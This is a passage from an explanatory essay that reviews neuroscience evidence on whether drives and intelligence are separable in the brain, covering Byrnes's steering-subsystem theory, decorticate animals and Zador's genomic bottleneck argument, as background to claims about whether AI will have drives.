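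Homeostatic reinforcement learning partly explains the result, because it makes reward depend on the state of the body. But as Yoshida and colleagues point out, most studies of it have used learners with no model of their own bodies or surroundings. Such a learner finds out what is good in a given state only by being in that state, but these rats had never been short of salt.

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. When rats had to remember which action had once earned them salt, salt-deprived animals did not choose it until they had tasted salt again while deprived. Robinson and Berridge think their rats behaved differently because they had a distinctive object in front of them, which could itself become attractive. They also admit that learning to like the sugar lever may have helped draw the rats to another lever.

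Dopamine's part in salt hunger is less clear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that dopamine neurons' response to the taste of salt depended on how much the animal needed salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies Keramati and Gutkin's theory to such responses. But in the 2019 study, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that researchers usually consider central to motivation, did not affect the animals' appetite for salt. So dopamine may help animals learn about salt even if wanting salt doesn't require dopamine signaling in that region.

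### Concepts that the genome cannot locate

Salt is an easy case. The tongue has receptors for it, and the nerves from those receptors reach the same part of the brainstem in every rat, so evolution could connect the taste of salt to the need for it. People also care a great deal about money and colleagues, though no receptor responds to either.

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that the genome can't directly link innate drives to learned concepts. He assumes that the cortex begins life with more or less random connections and builds up its concepts from experience. A person's concept of money is then some pattern of connections whose location depends on that person's history. The genome was fixed before that learning began, so it can't contain an instruction to connect the reward circuits to the neurons that represent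 money. Turner says an engineer who wants an AI system to value trees faces a similar problem. Before training starts, nobody knows which part of the network will come to represent trees, so nobody can write a reward function that reads that part's activity.

Turner concludes that no inherited circuit can detect when someone is thinking about their family, about cheating on a partner, or about a person of higher status. He makes an exception for anything the senses pick up directly. The genome could specify a detector for cute faces, for example, because the nerve fibres from the eye are in predictable places.

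Turner argues that people born blind develop a very different layout of the cortex and still care about other people. This is his answer to the objection that concepts might form in predictable places if everyone learns edges first, then shapes, then people. In the essay he put the chance that the genome has direct access to several interesting kinds of thought at under 4 percent. He raised this to 8 percent after talking to a colleague and later lowered it to 3, partly because of old research showing that pecking in chicks, which looks innate, develops out of movements they make inside the egg.

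Turner's main example is death, which is relevant to the "survival instinct" in Zador and LeCun's essay. An inherited circuit can make an animal run from a looming shadow, but if Turner is right, it can't make anyone afraid of death itself, because a child has to learn what death is.

A critical review of the essay also pointed out that evolution built circuits to regulate the body long before there was a cortex. The cortex learns to predict signals from the body, and in doing so it connects its concepts to those older circuits. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon is enough to set off bodily fear. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked what evidence there was that the connection extends to abstract ideas. In both positions, the genome specifies only one end of the connection, and learning has to supply the other.

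### Byrnes's answer

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has proposed a detailed mechanism for how learning connects innate drives to things an animal isn't born knowing about. Turner's essay refers to his earlier work on a closely related problem.

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and most of the striatum. Its connections start out random, and experience shapes them. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it determines what counts as rewarding. The genome specifies most of its wiring. It has no concepts of its own, but it does some simple sensory processing. For example, the superior colliculus responds to looming shadows.

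What connects the two is a large set of learned predictors that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors. He expects to find them mostly in the striatum and nearby areas, and there may be hundreds or thousands of them. Each one learns to predict a single signal in the steering subsystem, such as the one for a sweet taste, for goosebumps or for crying. A child's first encounters with chocolate show how this would work:

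1. The child bites into a piece. Nerves from the tongue carry the sweet taste to the steering subsystem, which responds to sweetness from birth.
2. The steering subsystem sends a signal back to the Thought Assessor for sweetness, in effect a correction, because the Assessor had not predicted any.
3. The Assessor receives input from a great many neurons in the cortex. It strengthens its connections from those that were active just before the taste, such as the neurons that represent the wrapper, and over time it loses the ones that don't help it predict.
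4. The next time the child sees the wrapper, or only thinks of it, the Assessor predicts sweetness before anything has reached the tongue.
5. This prediction goes to the steering subsystem along a connection that the genome specified. Activity in that connection always means that something sweet is on its way, whatever the child was thinking of.
6. The steering subsystem combines the prediction with information about the body, such as how hungry the child is, and produces an overall signal of good or bad. Thoughts that get a good signal persist and guide action, while thoughts that get a bad one give way to others. The child starts planning how to get some chocolate.

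The genome only has to specify the Assessor's output and the signal that trains it. Training then determines which inputs the Assessor uses, so the genome does not have to specify where the brain will store the concept of chocolate.

This arrangement can also explain the salt experiment. During training, the rats' Assessor for overall value learned that the lever was bad, and a separate Assessor learned that it meant salt. When the rats became salt-deprived, the steering subsystem received a prediction of salt when the body badly needed it, and this overrode the forecast that the lever was bad. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) tries to reconcile this result with the experiments in which rats had to taste salt again first.

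Social feelings are much harder to explain. Asterisk's essay on the theory describes a researcher who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. Taste signals from the tongue can correct a wrong prediction about chocolate, but no sense organ detects disrespect, so it isn't clear what would train an Assessor for it.

In general, Byrnes thinks the training starts with crude signals in infancy and builds from there. He thinks laughter, for example, comes from a circuit in the hypothalamus that responds to signs of mild danger when the animal is otherwise safe. In a baby, tickling or peekaboo sets it off. An Assessor learns to predict the response, and as the child understands more, it comes to respond to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety. By adulthood, an awkward remark can cause laughter. Researchers have found circuits for laughter in rats by tickling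 them, according to Asterisk, but nobody has traced the later steps in a human brain.

Some evidence supports the idea that crude signals can lead to sophisticated concepts. Asterisk describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that starts with little more than a detector for one object moving another. Whatever causes the movement is usually a hand, so the model learns to recognise hands. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so with the help of a face detector the model can then learn to tell where someone is looking.

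*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026) collects Byrnes's latest ideas about how such training might work for compassion, spite and the sense of justice. The proposed mechanisms include simple visual rules in the superior colliculus, learning in the amygdala, and signals from the brainstem that direct attention and change how fast other areas learn. Byrnes describes the result as a sketch.

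### Imprinting in chicks

Filial imprinting is the clearest tested example of an inherited preference becoming attached to a learned target. A chick or gosling follows its own mother soon after hatching, although its genome cannot contain a description of her in particular. It inherits only a crude tendency to become attached to a conspicuous object nearby, especially a large one that moves, during a short period after hatching (around 13 to 16 hours in geese). In nature this object is nearly always the mother. Once the period is over, the bird keeps following whatever it learned to recognise.

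The best evidence that the inherited part of imprinting is crude is that young birds without their mother have imprinted on people, boots and boxes. If the genome specified a detailed picture of a goose, a gosling should not imprint on a boot.

Byrnes suggests, as a plausible guess, that the bird's equivalent of the superior colliculus detects a mother-like object and uses it to train a Thought Assessor, which stops learning when the imprinting period ends. Imprinting is well established, but it has not been established that Thought Assessors produce it.

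A commenter on Turner's essay argued that imprinting is an example of a general method he called proxy matching. In proxy matching, the genome specifies a simple detector that happens to pick out the right concept at the right stage of development, and the learned concept then takes over from the detector. He thought that sexual attraction, empathy and jealousy might all develop this way, and he compared mistakes such as getting angry at inanimate objects to imprinting on a boot. Turner was not persuaded. He replied that imprinting falls under his exception for the senses, because a gosling can see its mother, and he could not think of any simple cue that would reliably pick out the idea of being cheated.

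An inherited influence can be even weaker than a proxy. Another commenter noted that researchers used to think people innately feared snakes and spiders, but have moved towards the view that people only pay extra attention to those shapes. That attention makes people more likely to learn to fear the animals.

Turner's challenge about cheating still seems to me the right one to put to these proposals.

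### How much of Byrnes's theory is established?

Good experimental evidence supports the parts of the theory about simple rewards. The responses of dopamine neurons in monkeys roughly match the prediction error formula, and the salt experiment shows that the state of the body can immediately change the value of a learned cue.

Brains also seem to use many separate training signals, as the theory requires. Asterisk reports that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different part of the fly's main learning centre. In songbirds, learned information can affect the reward itself. A young bird memorises an older bird's particular song, which no gene specifies, and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memorised version. The brain suppresses these error signals when the bird sings to a potential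 mate.

The rest of the theory is conjecture. Nobody has identified a set of neurons that fully matches Byrnes's description of Thought Assessors, and there is no agreed account of how any human social instinct becomes linked to the concepts it applies to. It is also debatable how much of the cortex starts from scratch. Asterisk's writer, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it would take large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years.

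### Acquired wants

Even if Byrnes is wrong about the mechanism, the evidence on learned rewards implies that many of the things adults want are acquired. Nobody is born wanting money. A child learns that money buys sweets and toys, and it gains value in much the same way as the light did in the monkey experiment. Because money buys so many things, the wish for it doesn't go away after a meal, as hunger does. This wish is a drive-like disposition with no inherited circuit dedicated to it.

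The same probably applies to ambition. Byrnes thinks people inherit a drive to be liked and admired, but a wish to become a professor or a prime minister also depends on knowing that such positions exist and bring admiration. People with much the same inherited drives can therefore have very different ambitions. If Turner is right about death, the wish to live to ninety is also partly learned.

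## Are drives and intelligence separate systems in the brain?

The argument that AI will have no drives depends on the brain's circuits for wanting and thinking being separate enough that an engineer could copy the thinking circuits and leave out the wanting ones. The most direct test is to remove an animal's cortex and see which behaviors remain.

### Rats and cats without a cortex

*Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) summarizes such experiments, relying mainly on a 1990 review by the neuroscientist Ian Whishaw. After recovering from surgery, rats with no cortex stand, climb, groom, swim, eat and defend themselves. A casual observer would notice nothing wrong with them in an ordinary cage. Both sexes can mate with normal partners, although parts of the usual sequence are missing, and females that lost their cortex at birth can raise pups to maturity.

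In *Behavioural repertory of cats without cerebral cortex from infancy*, Bjursten, Norrsell and Norrsell (1976) removed the cortex from newborn kittens and followed them into adulthood. The cats ate, drank and groomed themselves adequately, and the females showed adequate sexual and maternal behaviour.

Rage also survives removal of the cortex, in an exaggerated form. In the 1920s the physiologist Philip Bard removed the cortex and other parts of the forebrain from cats, which then hissed, arched their backs and lashed out at a light touch. The outbursts stopped only when Bard also removed the rear part of the hypothalamus. So the cortex is not the source of rage, though it normally seems to restrain and direct it.

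The experiments on play are the most informative, because they separate the wish to do something from skill at doing it. Young rats play by wrestling, and one often pins the other on its back. Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, found that pairs of rats without a cortex pinned each other about half as often as normal pairs, but invited each other to play just as much and played just as vigorously. *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats* also found a 50 percent drop in pinning, but no drop in how often the rats attacked or defended themselves. Panksepp and colleagues suspected that clumsiness and a poorer sense of touch explained the drop. When they removed only the parietal cortex, which processes touch, pinning fell by 65 percent, and when they also numbed the skin on the rats' backs, it stopped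 altogether.

Rats without a cortex do lose a good deal. According to *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, they stop hoarding food, care for their young less well and cannot reason abstractly about places. They quickly learn to avoid an object that shocks them, but they don't bury it in sawdust as normal rats do, possibly because they lack the motor control. The review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* adds that they often do normal things at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Hoarding looks like a drive in its own right, but it might equally be ordinary hunger combined with a memory for places, in which case the cortex supplies the memory.

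These results strongly support the first half of the anatomical claim, that basic drives do not need a cortex, but give less support to the second half, that intelligence does. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes an experiment in which rats that had lost 98.8 percent of their neocortex (the main, six-layered part of the cortex) learned to run through an apparatus for food in as many trials as normal rats. Two of Bjursten and colleagues' cats learned to tell visual patterns apart in a maze. Removing the cortex leaves the striatum, which also learns, so the animal still has more than inherited circuits.

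In *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, Grill and Norgren studied ten rats whose brainstems had been disconnected from the hypothalamus and the rest of the forebrain. The rats reacted to tastes much as intact rats do. Left undisturbed, they groomed but otherwise did nothing and stayed where they were, although a tail pinch or a squirt of water could make them run and jump with good coordination. The brainstem alone seems to produce reactions but not the searching that distinguishes a drive from a reflex.

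### Children born with almost no cortex

People rely on their cortex far more than rats do. An adult who loses most of it on both sides usually ends up in a vegetative state, awake but apparently unaware. Merker argues that this doesn't show what the brainstem could do by itself, because in an adult such damage also disrupts brainstem circuits that had come to depend on input from the cortex. He therefore looked at children who had never had much cortex.

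In hydranencephaly, a fetus loses most of its cerebral hemispheres, often because of a stroke in the womb, and fluid fills the space. Merker joined an online group for parents of children with the condition, read more than 26,000 of their messages, and in 2004 spent a week with five of the families. The children smiled and laughed when pleased, and cried or arched their backs when displeased. They preferred some people, toys and tunes to others. A few had learned to kick at hanging trinkets to make a noise, or to switch on a favourite toy.

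Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, followed this up with a survey of 108 caregivers. Not everyone answered every question.

| Caregivers were asked whether the child ... | Yes |
|---|---|
| feels pain | 96% |
| knows the immediate family | 91% |
| smiles | 89% |
| shows fear or dislike | 67% |
| anticipates events, such as a regular television programme | 37% |
| shows signs of wanting more during play | 34% |
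| can make choices | 27% |
| reaches for objects | 26% |
| uses any words meaningfully | 14% |

Most caregivers reported emotion and recognition, but far fewer reported anything like planning or language. This pattern would be expected if feelings come from below the cortex and thinking from within it. But the children's severe motor disabilities would also make choosing and reaching hard to see, even in a child who wanted something. The caregivers were volunteers from support groups, and parents may read more into a smile than a stranger would. The clinical review *Hydranencephaly* gives a much bleaker picture, reporting that most affected children die before birth and that survivors usually have impaired sight, stiff limbs and cognitive delay.

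Merker also argues that whatever cortex remains does not explain the behaviour, because the children's abilities do not match the parts that survive. Some visual cortex often survives and auditory cortex rarely does, yet these children generally hear better than they see. In the survey, 93 percent of caregivers said the child could hear, but only 31 percent gave a plain yes for sight. Merker also cites a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926. She had no brain tissue above the thalamus, the relay station beneath the cortex, but she still smiled.

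Merker's subject is consciousness, and smiling is not a drive, but his evidence suggests that liking, disliking and distress can occur in a person with very little cortex. It is much weaker evidence about whether more specific wants, such as the wish for praise, could develop without a cortex.

### What the count of cell types shows

A newer argument for separation comes from counting the kinds of neuron in each part of the brain. Biologists can now measure which genes are active in each of millions of cells and group cells with similar gene activity into types. The mouse brain atlases that several teams published in 2023 contain just over 5,300 types of neuron, according to *Can We Explain Thousands of Molecularly Identified Mouse Neuronal Types?*.

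Most of these cell types are not in the cortex. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* counted the cell types needed to account for 95 percent of the mapped cells in each structure. Among twelve main regions, the midbrain had the most, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which form the lower brainstem. The periaqueductal grey, which helps produce flight and freezing, was one of the most varied structures.

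In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Fei Chen and Evan Macosko of the Broad Institute adopt Steven Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. They argue that the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, runs general-purpose learning algorithms, so it can grow by adding copies of the same few kinds of cell, much as engineers enlarge a neural network by adding weights. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, has to solve hundreds of unrelated problems, each with its own circuit. Swallowing, for instance, requires dozens of muscles to contract in order while the animal is not breathing in. The steering subsystem can therefore only do more by acquiring new kinds of cell.

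Chen and Macosko express the difference as two power laws. The number of neuron types grows proportionally more slowly than the number of neurons in the learning regions, and proportionally faster in the steering regions. They think this could explain how the human cortex came to be twice the size of a chimpanzee's in only six million years. The cells that produce the cortex would only have had to keep dividing for longer, without any new design.

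The count is solid, but its meaning is open to argument. Researchers defined the types by gene activity, which doesn't reveal what a cell does. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (2023), which describes another of the atlases, found that the lower parts of the brain have many types that tend to be very similar, while the upper parts have fewer types that differ more. That fits poorly with Chen and Macosko's picture of highly distinct, custom-built cells. *Can We Explain Thousands of Molecularly Identified Mouse Neuronal Types?* suggests that much of the variety comes from where in the embryo each cell forms. This need not conflict with Chen and Macosko's explanation, since evolution could have put the variety to use, but it means that the number of types alone can't show what they are for.

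Variety in cell types also isn't specific to drives. Chen and Macosko begin their paper with the retina, which has dozens of cell types in precise, inherited circuits but no drives. This variety probably indicates how much of a region's work the genome specifies in detail, and in the brainstem that work includes breathing and eye movements as well as drives. The paper also isn't independent support for Byrnes's theory, because Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and helping during the writing.

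### The trouble with the "reptilian brain"

Popular versions of the split usually include an account of how the brain evolved. In the 1960s and 1970s, the neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed that the human brain has three layers, which evolved one after another. In his model, a reptilian core handles instinct, a limbic layer from early mammals handles emotion, and the neocortex on top handles reason. Jeff Hawkins's division into "old brain" and "new brain" is a two-layer version.

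Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) wrote *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* to tell psychologists that specialists in the evolution of nervous systems had long rejected this story. The common ancestor of all vertebrates already had a hypothalamus and a pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. Both have been changing ever since, so a lizard's brain is not an earlier version of ours. Evolution did not add new structures on top of old ones, and complex behaviour did not require a new layer.

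This refutes the idea that human reason is a recent addition to an unchanged animal. It is weaker evidence against the idea that drives and learning depend on different circuits, because two systems can be equally old and still do different jobs. Chen and Macosko make this argument, noting that even fruit flies have a separate learning centre. They also argue that the steering subsystem holds compassion and curiosity as well as "base" urges. If they are right, an engineer who left it out would lose compassion and curiosity along with aggression and greed.

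### Motivation in the cortex and learning below it

A stronger objection is that the cortex takes part in wanting. When monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices, some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, fire according to how much the monkey values the juice on offer, whichever juice it is. Another part of the cortex, the insula, receives signals from the internal organs. In mice, it responds much more to food cues when the animal is hungry than when it is full. Switching on the AgRP hunger neurons in a full mouse restores the response, so the insula's activity depends partly on a drive that starts in the hypothalamus.

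Damage to the insula can remove a want. Some smokers who had strokes there quit at once and said they no longer felt any urge to smoke. But nicotine craving is acquired, so losing it is not like losing an innate drive such as hunger. The insula also doesn't seem to be where all feeling happens. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* recounts an interview with a patient after an infection had destroyed his insula on both sides. When asked what he would say if told that his mind was somebody else's, he joked by asking when the transplant had taken place.

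The evidence fits a division of labour in which circuits below the cortex detect what the body needs, and the cortex estimates how much particular things are worth given that need. This makes the cortex part of the motivational system, so assigning drives to one brain region and intelligence to another is too simple.

Experience also changes the supposedly fixed circuits, as two studies cited by Chen and Macosko show. *Rapid rewiring of arcuate nucleus feeding circuits by leptin* (2004) found that the hormone leptin alters the connections onto hunger-related neurons within hours in mice that cannot make it themselves. *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP* (2020) found that fighting strengthens connections in the hypothalamus of male mice, which makes them more aggressive later. LTP, or long-term potentiation, is a lasting increase in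 the strength of a connection, best known as a mechanism of memory in the hippocampus. Chen and Macosko compare these changes to updating a few variables in a program, in contrast to the wholesale learning in the cortex. That seems fair for leptin. The change after fighting looks more like ordinary learning, although it adjusts the strength of one existing behaviour and doesn't teach the mouse anything new about the world.

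The cortex also has some innate structure. Chemical gradients in the embryo determine roughly where the areas for vision and touch will form, and some neurons in the visual cortex already respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle when a young animal first opens its eyes. It is uncertain how much of the cortex's organization is innate. When researchers at Harvard raised macaques without letting them see faces, the monkeys developed patches of cortex that respond to hands but not the patches that normally respond to faces. An inherited layout seems to guide where learning happens without supplying the concepts.

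This inherited structure in the cortex shows that "innate" does not mean "subcortical." But none of it is a drive, and it leaves open whether intelligence can work without drives.

### What happens to thought without motivation

The animals without a cortex show that drives can operate with much less intelligence. The argument about AI requires intelligence without drives, and the evidence from brains supports that less well.

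Patients with akinetic mutism are awake and not paralysed, and they may follow people with their eyes, but they hardly ever move or speak. The usual cause is damage to the inner surface of both frontal lobes, including the anterior cingulate cortex, but midbrain damage can also cause it. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and a colleague described a woman who developed the condition after a stroke. When she recovered, she said that she had been able to follow conversations but had nothing to say, that her mind had been empty and that nothing had mattered.

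Her understanding of speech had evidently survived, so motivation and comprehension are distinct. But she was not using her intelligence for anything, and by her own account she thought little while she was silent. The location of the damage also makes it hard to separate drives neatly from intelligence, since a stroke in the cortex had taken away her motivation. Drugs that imitate dopamine help some patients with the condition, which suggests that the frontal areas and the dopamine neurons of the midbrain are parts of one circuit.

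Mice that cannot make dopamine show something similar. Richard Palmiter's laboratory at the University of Washington bred such mice in the 1990s. They seemed normal at birth, but after a couple of weeks they moved less and less, stopped eating and starved. A daily injection of L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, kept them alive. When the drug wore off, they sat still again, though they would swallow food that someone put in their mouths.

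Dopamine also helps control movement, as Parkinson's disease shows, so the mice might have starved because they found it hard to move. A later experiment showed that this explanation is incomplete. Researchers gave caffeine to mice without dopamine so that they would move, and put them in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. When the mice later received L-dopa, their choices showed that they had learned where the food was. They could learn about a reward without dopamine, but they needed dopamine to go and get it. The researchers had not altered the mice's hunger neurons, so the missing part was probably the link between needing food and acting, rather than the need itself.

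Losing a single drive does far less harm. People with a rare mutation that keeps their pain nerves from signaling injure themselves constantly but usually have normal intelligence. A woman known as S.M., who lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain, reasons normally but shows almost no fear of snakes or of people who threaten her. She did panic when researchers had her breathe air rich in carbon dioxide, so fear apparently has more than one source. Intelligence does not seem to need any particular drive, but people to whom nothing matters make very little use of their intelligence.

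### How far the two can be separated

Hunger, thirst, rage and the wish to play are fairly separate from intelligence in the brain's anatomy, since all four survive the loss of the cortex in recognisable form. The separation is less clear for more complicated motives. Nobody has shown that ambition or a craving for cigarettes can exist without a cortex, and there are reasons to doubt that they can.

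Drives can work mostly without intelligence, but intelligence goes largely unused without drives. A rat with no cortex still pursues food and company, if clumsily. A person or mouse that has lost motivation keeps much of what it knows but stops using it. This is evidence against the idea that intelligence can operate without anything to motivate it, but it doesn't show that the motivation must be an animal drive. The brain evidence can't show whether thinking needs hunger, fear or something like them, or just some way of ranking outcomes, because every brain studied so far gets its rankings from drives, at least at first.

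Drives and intelligence are hardest to separate in development, because a child's knowledge of the world and sense of what matters develop together. Removing an adult's hunger would not by itself remove their love of cooking.

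## What does Zador's genomic bottleneck argument show?

In *A critique of pure learning*, published in August 2019, Anthony Zador argued that animals inherit most of their behaviour. About a month later, he and Yann LeCun argued that AI will have no wish to take over. The two arguments have different subjects, although the first may look like the scientific basis for the second. Zador (2019) asks how newborn animals can do so much so soon. He hoped the answer would help engineers build AI that learns from less data.

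### Animals that are competent too soon

Zador starts by comparing how much labelled data AI systems and children need. In 2019 the best image-recognition systems learned from labelled pictures, and one system that answered questions about images had needed more than ten million labelled examples. To get that many in a year, a child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night. Many AI researchers, including LeCun, concluded that children must learn mostly without labels, by finding patterns in what they see and hear.

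Zador doubts that this is enough, because other animals have much less time to learn than children do. Spiders can hunt from birth, colts can walk within hours, and squirrels can leap between trees within months. Even a very clever learning method would have little experience to learn from in the first hours of life, so Zador concludes that much of what these animals do must be innate.

The squirrel is a weak example, since a few months is plenty of time to practise. Zador's best evidence comes from deer mice. Some species dig burrows with much longer and more complex tunnels than closely related species do. When foster mothers of one species raised pups of another, the pups grew up to dig like their biological parents. In the slides for his talk *Critique of Pure Learning*, Zador also uses a rescued beaver to argue that beavers do not learn dam-building from their parents.

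The fostering experiment shows that the mice were not copying their mothers, but it doesn't show what they inherited. It might be something like a plan of the burrow, or it might be an urge to dig that fades only when the tunnel reaches a certain length, which would be close to a drive.

Zador also explains why evolution would favour innate abilities. If one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level from birth, and a rival starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species' young will survive that month. They can also breed sooner, so the first species will outcompete its rival. Learning is useful when the surroundings change too fast for a species to adapt genetically. A fruit-eating animal could inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

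In his abstract, Zador concludes that the genome encodes most animal behaviour. Elsewhere in the paper he usually writes "much" or "a large component", which fits the evidence better because he lists examples of innate behaviours but doesn't count how many behaviours are innate. "Most" is a safer claim for insects than for mammals.

Some researchers think even Zador's weaker claim gives too little credit to early experience. In the interview *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, Middlebrooks (2024) brought up Justin Wood, who raises newly hatched chicks in boxes that control everything they see. Wood used to believe that much of the mind is innate and now believes that nearly all of it is learned. Zador replied that the answer is always both innateness and learning. He also said that Wood was wrong, but admitted that he did not know Wood's work.

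### A genome too small to list the connections

If newborn animals are so capable, their genomes must somehow specify their brains. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* could in principle specify each connection individually. The worm has only 302 neurons, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a table of every possible connection between these neurons would take about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits.

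Zador's calculation for humans comes out very differently:

- **The genome.** It has about 3 billion nucleotides. Each is one of four chemical letters, so it carries 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits in total, or three quarters of a gigabyte.
- **The connections.** The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ synapses each, or about 10¹⁴ synapses.
- **The cost of listing them.** Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. Recording where every synapse leads would therefore take 10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

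Dividing the last figure by the first gives a shortfall of about 600,000-fold. Zador calls it "at least six orders of magnitude", or a millionfold, which is slightly too high on his own numbers. Shuvaev and colleagues put it at five to six orders of magnitude. These differences do not affect the argument, because the calculation understates the shortfall. It assumes that every nucleotide goes towards wiring the brain, and it ignores the strength of each connection.

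The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain, which development then carries out. A very short rule can produce a large network. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size, though only a simple one. Zador uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the limit on how much information the genome can carry.

Zador suspects that the bottleneck is useful. A short description has no room for accidental details, so it should keep whatever works in many situations. He points out that evolution could have given humans a bigger genome, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times larger. Even a genome of that size would be about 15,000 times too small to list the human brain's connections.

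Zador's calculation limits how much information an animal can inherit, but that information could encode either detailed instincts or a good way of learning. One of his own examples of a short rule is to take the rules of Go and find the network that plays it best, which amounts to an instruction to learn. Someone who thought that babies were born as blank slates could accept every number in the calculation, so the case for innate behaviour has to rest on the examples of mice and spiders.

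### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador and his Cold Spring Harbor colleague Alexei Koulakov, tested whether a short description can produce a neural network that works before it has learned anything. They used a large network to do the task and a much smaller "genomic network" to represent the genome.

Every neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair fills in all the weights of the large network. For the image tasks, training repeated three steps 500 times:

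1. Train the large network on the task for a while.
2. Train the genomic network to reproduce the large network's weights as closely as it can.
3. Use the genomic network's version of the weights as the large network's new starting point.

In principle, the aim is to minimise

*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + λ*H*(*G*)

where *G* is the genome, *E*₀ is the large network's error before any training of its own, *H* is the size of the genome, and λ sets how much size matters compared with error. In practice, the researchers chose a size and then made the error as small as they could.

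They tested the method on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs of things like cats and aeroplanes. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time on either task.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct when trained normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
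| Photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, performance fell to chance. The genomic network had therefore captured how the weights were arranged, not just their typical sizes.

The method also worked for BeamRider, a video game about shooting down enemy ships. A network with 3.3 million weights played almost as well after 492-fold compression as it had after full training, and still played very well at about 3,500-fold.

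Results were mixed when the researchers moved a compressed network to a new task. A network compressed on digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one starting from scratch. A network compressed on photographs did help with reading house numbers, and it did as well as a direct copy of all the original weights, although the genomic networks contained 92 times fewer parameters.

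Transferring only the network's first layer, which picks out simple visual features, worked better with compression. The network then reached 50 percent accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the training data, compared with 4.8 when the layer was copied directly. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, probably because those layers had specialised in the original photographs.

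Compression mainly gave networks a higher starting score on their original task. They then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that score. In his 2019 paper, Zador had expected innate structure to let animals learn very rapidly, but compression did not make these networks learn the task any faster.

In one experiment, a simulated cheetah earned reward for running fast with little force. Ordinary networks often learned strange ways to move, such as tumbling on their heads or sliding on their backs. Networks that started from a 4.9-fold compressed genome learned only normal running. When the researchers raised gravity by half, the compressed-genome networks did badly at first but recovered after several hundred attempts, much sooner than the ordinary networks, which had to unlearn their strange movements. Shuvaev and colleagues think compression filters out solutions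 that depend on quirks of the training environment. That would be useful if it held generally, but this was one small simulation with four training runs per condition.

The experiment shows that a short genome can specify a skilled network. It is weaker evidence that animal genomes do so. The largest successful compression was a few thousandfold, far less than the human brain would need. However, Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks might compress much further. Engineers also already knew that they could delete about 90 percent of a typical network's weights with little loss of performance. In the second step, the genome copies what the large network has just learned. Animals do not pass on their learning this way, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge.

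Other researchers have developed the idea further. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome encodes a range of likely strengths for each connection, and chance determines the exact strength. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the method to networks made of repeated modules with internal feedback. On both tasks in that study, the generated networks performed as well as directly trained ones, and their weights were far more compressible.

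### What the argument implies about drives

In his 2019 paper, Zador gives examples of inherited structure in intelligence as well as in drives, so he is not arguing that drives are innate and intelligence is learned. He mentions feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating as problems every animal has to solve, and his examples of innate likes and dislikes include a shark's attraction to blood and a rat's aversion to fox urine. As an example of inherited structure in intelligence, he notes that young rats form a rudimentary map of space the first time they explore outside the nest. He also thinks inherited circuits help children learn language and recognise faces.

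Zador thinks evolution supplied much of both drives and intellect, so the paper does not support the idea that evolution supplied only the drives and left intellect to learning. He advises engineers to give AI more built-in structure to make it more capable, but he does not discuss whether that structure would also give it any drives.

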